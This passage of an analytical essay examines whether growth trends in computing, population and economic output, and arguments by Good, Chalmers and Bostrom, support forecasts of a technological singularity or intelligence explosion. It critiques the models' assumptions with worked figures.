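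The model treats the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and because the shocks accumulate, the effect of a bad year persists. The forecaster must also estimate the drift from a short record, often only 15 or 20 data points. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of yearly changes in the record, the variance of the logarithmic error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/m). With K = 0.1 and m = 15, a typical error is a factor of 1.3 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 2.6 after thirty.

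Farmer and Lafond found that, after rescaling, the errors for many technologies and forecasting periods followed the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore use the errors from all of them to estimate the margin of error for any one. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at only about 5%. Their records include some sudden changes of trend, but not ones large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. This method is considerably better than fitting a curve to a single history because it tests the same rule on many cases, as Popper wanted.

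The rule doesn't support a law of accelerating returns for technology in general. A reviewer on LessWrong, in *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, suspected Kurzweil of choosing convenient examples, and a reader replied that the complaint wasn't much use without specifics. Farmer and Lafond provide some: solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, but coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, adjusted for inflation, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. Even the successful technologies in their model improve at a steady percentage rather than an accelerating one.

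A lawlike regularity must also imply what would happen if conditions changed. Béla Nagy and colleagues studied this in 2013 by testing several forecasting rules on 62 technologies. In Moore's law, cost falls with time. In Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative production doubles. According to Farmer and Lafond, these two rules roughly tied for first place, although they fault the study's statistical model for not letting shocks accumulate. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) reports that the square root of the logarithm of the overall error grew by about 2.5% for every year of the forecast. If errors start at zero, the logarithm reaches 0.25 after 20 years, which is an error of a factor of 1.3 if the logarithm is natural or 1.8 if it is base 10.

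Moore's law and Wright's law fit the data about equally well because production had also been growing exponentially. Suppose that production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, which matches the steady exponential decline that Moore's law describes. The laws give different predictions if production stops growing, because progress then slows under Wright's law but not under Moore's. Someone who expects a break in history needs to know which law holds, but most of the historical data are consistent with both.

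### Eighteen times the research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated the effective number of semiconductor researchers, an input that Kurzweil's equations leave out. They divided companies' spending on semiconductor research by the wages of skilled workers. The resulting number rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density went on doubling about every two years. Research productivity, the percentage improvement per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or almost 7% a year. Moravec's constant team of engineers could not have produced Moore's law, which took a growing team and a growing industry to pay for it.

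This gives numbers to the "complexity brake", an idea that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves put forward in 2011. They argued that the more scientists understand about something, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. They had in mind the brain and AI software, not chips. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, in which a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight.

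AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To write the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045 because progress in these fields is irregular and does not accelerate. AI Impacts objects that he gives no measure of how fast the fields are moving or how far they have to go. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book and had cited only his 2001 essay. Since then, engineers have got much further with building from scratch than Allen expected, by training large neural networks without a detailed theory of the brain. Allen had not allowed for more computing power partly replacing that understanding.

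Bloom and colleagues measured how much harder it became to increase the density of chips, and the rise in difficulty was fairly gradual. Density doubled about 21 times while research effort grew eighteenfold, so each doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before to take the same amount of time. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have taken 14% longer than the last, and growth would have been slower than exponential.

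If computers did all the research, as in Solomonoff's loop, and doubling computing power doubled the research effort, effort would rise by 100% with each doubling. Only a 14% rise was needed to keep the doubling time constant. Each doubling would therefore take 57% as long as the one before, and if the first took two years, infinitely many would fit into less than five years. The falling productivity that Bloom and colleagues found doesn't rule out such a runaway, because any rise in effort above 14% per doubling would shorten the intervals. But the calculation treats all research as computation. A chip company also has to build factories, wait for equipment and test its chips, and computers had not taken over that work between 1971 and 2014.

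### Where the growth comes from now

Training computation for the largest AI models has grown much faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that it had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better hardware explains only a small part of this growth. Epoch estimated that leading AI chips improve by about 30% a year in computing per dollar and about 40% a year in computing per unit of energy. If training computation grows fourfold in a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much, the remaining factor of about three has to come mainly from higher spending.

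Spending cannot triple every year for long. A training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost more than $100 trillion within 13 years, roughly the world's annual output. The recent curve therefore depends on a temporary condition even more clearly than Moore's law does.

Electricity is another constraint. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that their use would grow by about 15% a year, to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Even if all the hardware in data centres became 40% more efficient every year, their total computing power could grow by only about 60% a year with that electricity. The computing power used for training could grow faster for a while by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch concluded in 2024 that developers could probably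 keep up the growth in training compute until 2030, with electricity and chip manufacturing among the main constraints.

AI now contributes directly to some of this growth. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. It found a way of scheduling jobs that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, shortened the training of a Gemini model by 1%, and proposed a simplification that engineers built into the design of an upcoming AI chip. Kurzweil's equations describe this loop, in which AI improves the computers that run it. But the gains were small compared with an annual improvement of 30%, and someone would have to find new ones every year to affect the growth rate.

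AI seems less likely to speed up the construction of chip factories and power stations to the same degree, because much of that work is physical building and waiting for permits and equipment. AI contributes there mostly by attracting investors, who pay for more hardware because they expect AI to be profitable. This feedback from W to N, which Kurzweil's model left out, could make growth faster than his double exponential while it lasted, but it would stop if revenues fell short of investors' expectations.

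### Physical limits and missing software

Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that present chip technology could become roughly two hundred times more energy-efficient before reaching its limits. At an improvement of 40% a year, that would take about 16 years. The estimate is uncertain and applies only to one family of technologies, so Kurzweil could again expect a successor. Thermodynamics sets a more general limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, and a computer can use less energy only by running colder or by avoiding erasure.

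Modis expects a lack of demand to stop the growth of computing power long before physics does. Kurzweil forecast an ultimate computing power of 10^50 operations a second and beyond, which Modis thinks will prove too high by a factor of at least 10^25. His main reason is that nobody will want that much, just as drivers no longer demand ever faster cars. So far, however, AI has increased demand by giving companies a use for as many chips as they can buy.

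Computing power also doesn't measure how well computers use it. A machine performs the same number of calculations per second whether its program is good or bad, so better algorithms can bring gains that this measure misses. Even with a fixed program, ability may rise only slowly as computing power grows. Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near gives 10^16 calculations per second for a functional simulation of the brain and about 10^19 for one that includes the details of every neuron. On his curve, this thousandfold difference delays $1,000 hardware for a brain simulation by only eight years, from 2023 to 2031. But both figures cover only the hardware. Nobody yet knows how to write the simulation, and the curve doesn't predict when anyone will.

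## Population, ideas and economic output as the variable

Population has a far longer record than computing power, and it is the only candidate variable that may have had a period of runaway growth. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

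### A date for infinity

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them with a typical error of about 7%:

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The number of years left is raised to a power so close to 1 that the formula is nearly 179 billion divided by the years left. The formula solves dN/dt = kN^p with a growth exponent p of about 2, so growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes about half the remaining time.

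For 1900, the term in brackets is 126.87. Raised to the power 0.99, it comes to 121, so the formula gives a population of 1.48 billion. Thorstad puts the actual number at 1.6 billion. The table compares later years in the same way, using his figure for 1975 and United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
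| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

On 7 October 2026, 37 days before the predicted date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, roughly two hundred times the number alive.

For decades, though, population had appeared to be ahead of the forecast. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994. According to the physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, the data diverged from the curve around 2000.

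The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. It peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s, when the formula implied about 1.6%. By the late 1980s it had fallen to about 1.8%, while the formula implied 2.5%. Because population had run ahead of the curve, the total stayed above it for about twenty years after the growth rate dropped below the formula's rate. Anyone who checked only the total during those years would have missed that the forecast had begun to fail.

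Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, with the evidence each ruler had, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. He wanted governments to control population growth, and he and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family at just over two children.

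### More people, more ideas, more people

In most species, crowding slows population growth because individuals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. Eventually the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays better. This explains why growth might speed up as the population gets larger, but it is vague about the mechanism.

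In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer supplied the mechanism, a feedback loop between population and technology. A larger population contains more inventors, and everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it. Better technology then produces more food, and population rises until income per head falls back to subsistence.

In the version that Sandberg sets out, output is proportional to (AL)^(1−α), where A is technology, L is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller share of extra output that each extra person adds reflects the fixed supply of land. Holding output per head constant makes L proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is one third, for example, doubling technology supports four times as many people. Kremer then assumes that technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, so dA/dt = BLA, where B is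 a constant. Population grows (1−α)/α times as fast as technology in percentage terms, which gives

dL/dt = [B(1−α)/α]L²

The growth exponent is 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster found in the data. Neither link would be enough on its own, because technology would grow only exponentially if population were fixed, and population would stop growing at the number the land could feed if technology were fixed.

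Kremer found that the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size for most of the last million years. Separately, he compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If people are the source of ideas, the regions with more people should have advanced faster. By 1500, the regions did rank by size in technological development, with the Old World first and Tasmania last. This is better evidence than a fitted curve because it is closer to an experiment in which similar societies start at different sizes. But there are only a handful of cases, and the larger regions also had more plants and animals to domesticate.

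### The return path fails

Kremer's second link assumes that people turn extra output into extra children, but as societies grew rich, people had fewer children. French families began shrinking in the late eighteenth century, and families in most of western Europe followed in the nineteenth. Women worldwide now have about 2.2 children on average, compared with about five in 1960. This is close to what von Foerster wanted, and it happened without a world government installing a peoplo-stat. Kremer, writing three decades after population growth peaked, allowed for the change with a version of his model in which population growth rises with income at low incomes and falls with income at high ones.

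The forecast fit nearly two thousand years of data well, and Kremer later gave it a plausible mechanism that may well have been at work for most of that time. It still failed, because the loop depended on how parents respond to income, and the world population total contained almost no information about how they would respond at incomes that most people had never had. Famine and lack of space were not responsible.

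Some of that information already existed in 1960. Despite the postwar baby boom, families in the richest countries were much smaller than they had been a century earlier. Von Foerster and his colleagues had used world totals to reduce the influence of migration and local fluctuations. This was sensible for fitting a curve, but it hid the differences between rich and poor countries. Checking whether richer populations have more children would have tested the link itself, which a better fit to the total could not have done.

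Sandberg reports that the systems theorist Francis Heylighen has defended the wider theory. Heylighen argues that parents with fewer children invest more in each, and that better-educated children contribute more to technology, so the loop could continue through greater skill instead of a larger population. Education has probably made up for part of the loss. This loop is weaker, though, because a fourfold harvest could once feed four times as many people, but nobody can study for four times as long as a university graduate.

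### Researchers and harder problems

The link from people to ideas also turned out to be weaker than Kremer had assumed. If the growth rate of technology were proportional to the number of people working on it, five times as many researchers would make it grow five times as fast. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had risen about fivefold since 1950, but productivity growth had not risen. He proposed a more general equation:

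dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of ideas, L is now the number of researchers, and δ scales their productivity. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Setting λ = 1 and β = 0 recovers Kremer's assumption.

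There is a good deal of evidence that β is above zero. The eighteenfold rise in research effort behind Moore's law is one example. Thorstad gives another from medicine, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δL^λ/A^β. Because A^β rises with A, growth stays steady only if L keeps growing. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the growth rate of ideas settles at λn/β. Bloom and colleagues, whose chip study supplied the eighteenfold figure, estimated β at about 3 for the US economy as a whole, taking λ as 1. With those values, the number of researchers has to grow by about 3% a year to produce 1% annual growth in ideas.

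With a fixed number of researchers, growth fades. If it starts at 1% a year and β is 3, it falls to 0.25% after a century. If the number of researchers instead shrinks by 1% a year, the stock of ideas never reaches 1.6 times its starting level. Jones examined this possibility in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then begin to fall. The number of researchers can grow faster than population for a while, as more countries take up research and a larger share of their people become researchers, but neither change can continue indefinitely.

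Technology used to raise the number of people, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that Jones attributed exponential progress to this population growth. Once the number of researchers no longer depends on A, the exponent on A is only 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

### Machines in place of children

Machines that do research could make L respond to A again, because better technology raises output, and people can use that output to build more machines. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled several versions of this idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). The outcome depends on how much of the economy is automated.

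Suppose first that machines do all the research but people still make all the goods. With a fixed workforce, output is proportional to A, and if a constant share of it is spent on research machines, their number roughly keeps pace with A. Replacing L with A in Jones's equation gives dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β). The model has a singularity only if this exponent is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. Chip research would meet this condition, because each doubling needed only 14% more effort than the last, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2. The economy as a whole, with β near 3, would not, because each advance would pay for too few additional machines to offset the greater difficulty of the next one.

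Now suppose that machines make the goods as well, including more machines. Their number can then grow exponentially even if technology stands still, much as a population of settlers grows on empty land. Exponentially growing research effort produces exponential growth in ideas, whatever the value of β, and better technology makes the machines multiply faster. The growth rate therefore keeps rising, and in the smooth equations it reaches infinity in finite time. This is Kremer's loop with machines where the children used to be. (The time it takes to build a factory would still rule out a literal infinity.)

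In *1960*, a blog post on von Foerster's forecast, Alexander (2019) describes the same change more informally. He writes that the singularity was cancelled when growing wealth stopped producing more people, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Sandberg summarizes a 1998 model by Robin Hanson in which machines that can replace human workers raise economic growth at least tenfold, with output doubling in months. Part of the reason is that factories can make such machines to meet demand, whereas children have to grow up before they can work. The model gets this result without assuming that technological progress itself speeds up.

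Aghion, Jones and Jones were much more cautious about partial automation. If production or research needs many different tasks and one task cannot replace another, the slowest tasks hold back the whole process, just as the sequential part of a program limits a computer with many processors. The outcome then depends on how nearly complete automation is and on whether people can find ways round the remaining tasks. The case for a restored loop is good as a conditional claim, but it requires machines to replace people in building and running things as well as in having ideas.

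### One accelerating curve or several phases

Total output may be a better variable than population, since it kept growing after families got smaller. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman did not expect that to happen, but took the result as a sign that the system that produced this history is unstable. He also showed that a version with exhaustible natural resources could collapse instead.

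World output has grown more slowly in recent decades than Roodman's model implies. It grew at about 5% a year in the 1960s and has averaged about 3% since, although the economy is now several times larger. The model treats each departure from the curve as an independent shock, so it predicts that growth will return immediately after a slow period to the rate implied by the size of the economy. If slow periods tend to last, as fifty years of data suggest, the predicted date of the singularity should be decades later even if the long-run pattern is real.

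Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) had already described history differently, as three phases of steady growth associated with hunting, farming and industry. In the figures Sandberg reports, output doubled every 224,000 years in the first phase, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. Each transition took less time than one doubling in the previous phase. Hanson found that these phases fit better than a hyperbola, which is not surprising, since they have more adjustable parameters.

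If another phase brought a similar jump, by a factor of 144 to 246, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson guessed that such a phase might begin this century, assuming that each phase lasts for a similar number of doublings. That assumption is based on two past transitions. Hanson's phases imply roughly steady growth until a new phase begins, whereas a hyperbola implies that growth should be accelerating now. The last fifty years look more like steady growth.

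Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, questioned the historical data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Estimates of ancient output are mostly calculated by multiplying population by an assumed income close to subsistence, and the population figures are often little better than guesses. He thought the records from before about 1500 were too poor to show a steady acceleration, and that the Industrial Revolution might have been a one-off change rather than a late stage of a process thousands of years old.

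The scale of the problem is easy to see in the ranges that the US Census Bureau has compiled from published estimates.

| Year | Von Foerster's formula (millions) | Published estimates (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 95 | 170 to 400 |
| 1000 | 187 | 254 to 345 |
| 1500 | 362 | 425 to 540 |

The formula is too low every time, and for AD 1 it is too low by almost half even against the lowest estimate. Its 7% error was therefore relative to the estimates that von Foerster had chosen. The compilation also gives one to ten million people for 10,000 BC. If 400 million people were alive in AD 1, population grew more slowly over the next 1,500 years than over the previous 10,000, but if only 170 million were, it grew faster. The data allow both, so they cannot show whether growth was accelerating before the modern period. Kremer's mechanism could still be right, but this part of the record supports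 it much less than the smooth curves suggest.

### Tests on modern statistics

Modern economic data are much better, and William Nordhaus used them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021) to look for runaway growth already under way. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

His main mechanism differs from Kremer's. Computers and software, which he calls information capital, keep getting cheaper and better, but people also need other goods, such as food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly come to dominate costs, and progress in computing eventually has little effect on growth. If it is above 1, information capital accounts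 for a growing share of production, and growth accelerates because the economy increasingly consists of computers making computers.

In one simulation, Nordhaus sets the elasticity at 1.25, keeps the workforce constant and lets capital improve by 10% a year. Growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years". *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this model. The growth rate of output rises without limit, but output is finite on every date, so there is no finite-time singularity. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but wages still soar because total income grows faster than that share shrinks.

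Nordhaus put six predictions of the theory to US data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive |
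| Fast productivity growth outside computing that official figures miss | Negative |

Two of the six tests were positive, but only weakly. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in the simulation, in about 2100. The other positive test implied a date more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

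The tests are good at detecting a runaway that has already begun to affect the economy. They are less useful for forecasting one, because they extend trends from a period when people did nearly all the research and most of the other work. If machines took over both, the trends would change for the reason Robert Lucas gave.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise with twelve indicators. In July 2026 it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence of a transformation, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. Output and productivity growth were among the neutral indicators. The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both ratings are partly a result of the method. The lab compares recent values with a trend that it holds flat from 2010, so an indicator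 can score highly by continuing to rise as it did before, and the lab says that both of these did.

The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output, because it was unsure whether a singularity would raise or lower that ratio. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise as information capital accumulated, and he counted a falling ratio as evidence against a singularity. The lab suggests that the ratio might eventually fall because each machine would produce more and more, in which case a fall could be a sign of a singularity.

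Even so, economists have become more willing to take the possibility seriously. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, the lab's director, was one of the organizers. The warning is compatible with the neutral indicators because they measure only the effects AI has had so far.

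A new indicator bears directly on the loop that broke in the 1960s. The lab traces how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately pays for capital instead of labour, through the whole chain of suppliers. At 100%, machines would make the product, its parts and the machines that produce them without human work, as a self-reproducing population of machines requires. For electronics, the figure has been flat or falling slightly. The highest figure for any industry is also flat, and lower than it was earlier this century.

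## Intelligence and the ability to design machines

Good expected a series of machines in which each is a better designer than the last. This differs from growth in the number of machines, which could happen without any of them becoming a better researcher. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step they think fails.

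### Three premises and a proportionality thesis

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long (within centuries).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades).
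3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise allows for "defeaters", which are circumstances or motives that stop a system from using an ability it has. A war or a decision not to build a successor could be a defeater. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle.

For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that engineers will either reach AI by a method they can improve or soon find such a method. Human reproduction is not such a method, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Learning systems fit this premise well, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

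The third premise depends on Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that the most intelligent people, at level 1, can just manage to design a machine at level 1.1. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one at 1.21, which can design one at 1.33, and the series passes 100 in the 49th generation.

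Suppose the thesis is slightly false, and a 1% rise in the designer's intelligence improves its best design by only 0.9%. The second machine is then 9% better than the first, the third is 8% better than the second, and the series never gets past 2.6. If the figure is 0.98%, the limit is 117, and the series still passes 100, but only after 168 generations. A larger first step also raises the limit. If people could start with a machine at level 2, even the 0.9% figure would give a limit of 1,024.

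The thesis serves as a law in this argument. From the second machine onwards, every step involves a designer that nobody has built, so Chalmers needs to know what such designers would achieve, and he can't infer that from a trend in the work of human designers. He notes that it would be enough if the thesis held for one class of systems and for about a hundred generations, which makes it the kind of limited regularity that Woodward's standard allows.

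Chalmers also concedes that an argument of this kind will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive idea of being far more intelligent than a human. This restriction is reasonable for the conclusion, but intuition is little help in checking whether a 10% gain in one generation leads to another 10% in the next.

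### An explosion without general intelligence

For readers who doubt that general intelligence exists or can be measured, Chalmers offers an argument that needs only two abilities, G and H. G must be self-amplifying, which requires two things. People must be able to create a system with more G than they have, and whenever a creator's G increases, the G of the best system it can create must increase at least proportionately. H must be an ability that people care about, and a high enough G must raise it past any given level. For example, G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

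In this version, runaway growth in one ability need not bring runaway growth in others. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise with design ability than that happiness would. He adds that H need not rise in the designers themselves, because better designers might be able to create happier systems without being happier.

Chalmers's condition allows H to grow much more slowly than G, though. Suppose that G rises by 10% a generation and that H is 1 plus the natural logarithm of G. H meets the condition because it eventually passes every level. But G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations, while H takes about 1,040. An explosion in programming skill could therefore bring only steady, undramatic progress in the ability people wanted.

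### Turing and the average person

Chalmers offers one historical example in support of proportionality. He suggests that the computer pioneer Alan Turing was relatively little better than an average person at designing things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example is only one point on the curve, and an unusually favourable one. Nobody had yet made the easy discoveries in computing, so a sceptic can accept that returns were excellent in Turing's day and still expect them to fall later.

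Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. The blog post *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) mentions the case of William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in clerical jobs.

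The fallback lets Chalmers replace intelligence with design ability throughout, but Thorstad gives another reason why the example of Turing then fails. It is not clear that Turing's computers could design anything, so this is not a case of a better designer producing a better designer. Thorstad also doubts that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, since Turing's designs are good evidence that it was large. The fallback improves the thesis but leaves it without the only historical example offered for it.

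Chalmers had already discussed the weakness of this step in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answers 26 commentaries on his article. He called proportionality the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had objected that a series of shrinking improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every improvement to exceed a fixed minimum. This answers McDermott's logical objection but doesn't show that each machine can make an improvement of that size.

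Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument for this. He finds it very unlikely that evolution has come close to the best possible mind. That is a good reason to think there is room for improvement, but it doesn't show how quickly the gains would shrink as intelligence rose. His better reply is that speed and numbers might be enough without any rise in intelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Such a being would be extraordinarily powerful even if proportionality failed just above the human level. But this reply changes the candidate variable from intelligence to computing speed and the number of machines.

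He also reports a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. Teaching people to teach is also teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects that to happen, because the limits of the human brain would probably reduce the gains from one generation of teachers to the next. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't make an intelligence explosion credible. For an intelligence explosion to be credible, proportionality has to be more plausible for designing machines than for teaching. It may well be, since machines aren't limited to the size of a human brain.

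### Where Bostrom's eighteen months come from

Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, the one that goes to infinity in 18 months, separates *optimization power* from *recalcitrance*, which the proportionality thesis combines. Optimization power O is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance R is the system's resistance to improvement. Intelligence I then grows at the rate dI/dt = O/R.

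In Bostrom's numerical case, outside researchers at first supply a constant effort c, and the system's intelligence I doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds more intelligence than the last with the same effort, so resistance R must be falling, and Bostrom sets it equal to 1/I. This gives dI/dt = cI, which is exponential growth. He also assumes that the system's own design effort equals its intelligence. When that effort matches the effort from outside, the system reaches what he calls the crossover, and from then on dI/dt = (c + I)I.

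If x is intelligence as a multiple of its level at the crossover, and t is the number of months since the crossover, the solution is x/(1 + x) = 2^(t/18 − 1). At month 18 the right-hand side reaches 1, so x is infinite. In this model the time from the crossover to infinity always equals the doubling time before the crossover, so if intelligence had been doubling every three years, it would become infinite three years after the crossover.

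The table keeps everything at the crossover the same, including the speed of progress, and changes only how recalcitrance responds to further gains.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to a thousandfold rise | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 18 months | Infinite at 18 months |
| Falls as 1/√I | 3.3 years | Infinite at 3.4 years |
| Constant | 13.5 years | Exponential |
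| Rises as √I | 129 years | As the square of time |
| Rises as I | 2,150 years | Linear |

The result therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that resistance falls in proportion as intelligence rises. Bostrom based this assumption on the history of computing, in which capacity had doubled about every 18 months. Thorstad replies that Bostrom misreads this history, because the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold rather than staying constant, and intelligence did not double every time hardware did.

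The first of these corrections makes little difference. Chip density rose so much faster than effort that the effort needed for each additional transistor on a given area fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If density stands in for intelligence in Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance falls roughly as 1/I^0.8, and intelligence becomes infinite at about 23 months instead of 18. Thorstad takes the same figures as evidence that recalcitrance was rising, which is right if progress is counted in doublings but wrong if it is counted in units, as in Bostrom's equation.

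His other correction matters more. If ability rises only with the logarithm of chip density, it gained about the same amount each year while effort kept rising. In that case, recalcitrance was also rising in Bostrom's sense, and Bostrom's equation no longer gives even exponential growth.

Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low resistance near the human level. A system that could read with a child's understanding but at a computer's speed could absorb a library in weeks, and its owners could buy more hardware as soon as it proved useful. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* answered that both reserves, of text and of hardware, seemed to have been used up already and that each could be used only once. This objection is stronger now, because developers train models on a large part of the public web and spend billions on hardware before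 any system takes over their research.

### Measuring resistance

Bostrom notes that anyone who knew how much effort was going into a system and how fast it was improving could calculate its recalcitrance. But that value cannot explain the growth it was calculated from, because the equation is then true whatever happens. Electrical resistance is also defined as a ratio, voltage divided by current. It supports predictions because the ratio for a copper wire barely changes when the voltage rises, and because an engineer can calculate it in advance from the wire's length, thickness and material. Recalcitrance would need similar support to be lawlike.

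MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, defended Bostrom against a related criticism in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It argued that Bostrom offered the equations only as an illustration, and that his claim that a fast or moderate explosion is likely doesn't presuppose that intelligence is a single number. This is fair, since Bostrom wrote that his expression was "merely qualitative" until someone specified how to measure its terms. But because the equations are only an illustration, the 18 months are not evidence that such an explosion is likely.

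Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to find recalcitrance without using a growth curve by analysing prediction, a task any capable system needs. A system that predicts by updating probabilities on evidence can improve in four ways. It can calculate the update more accurately or faster, start from better assumptions, or gather better data. Accuracy can't improve once the calculation is exact, and the hardware limits speed. Benthall adds that a system has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions except by learning from data. Only data has no known limit, and collecting it depends on the outside world. He concludes that a system can't get far by rewriting its own code.

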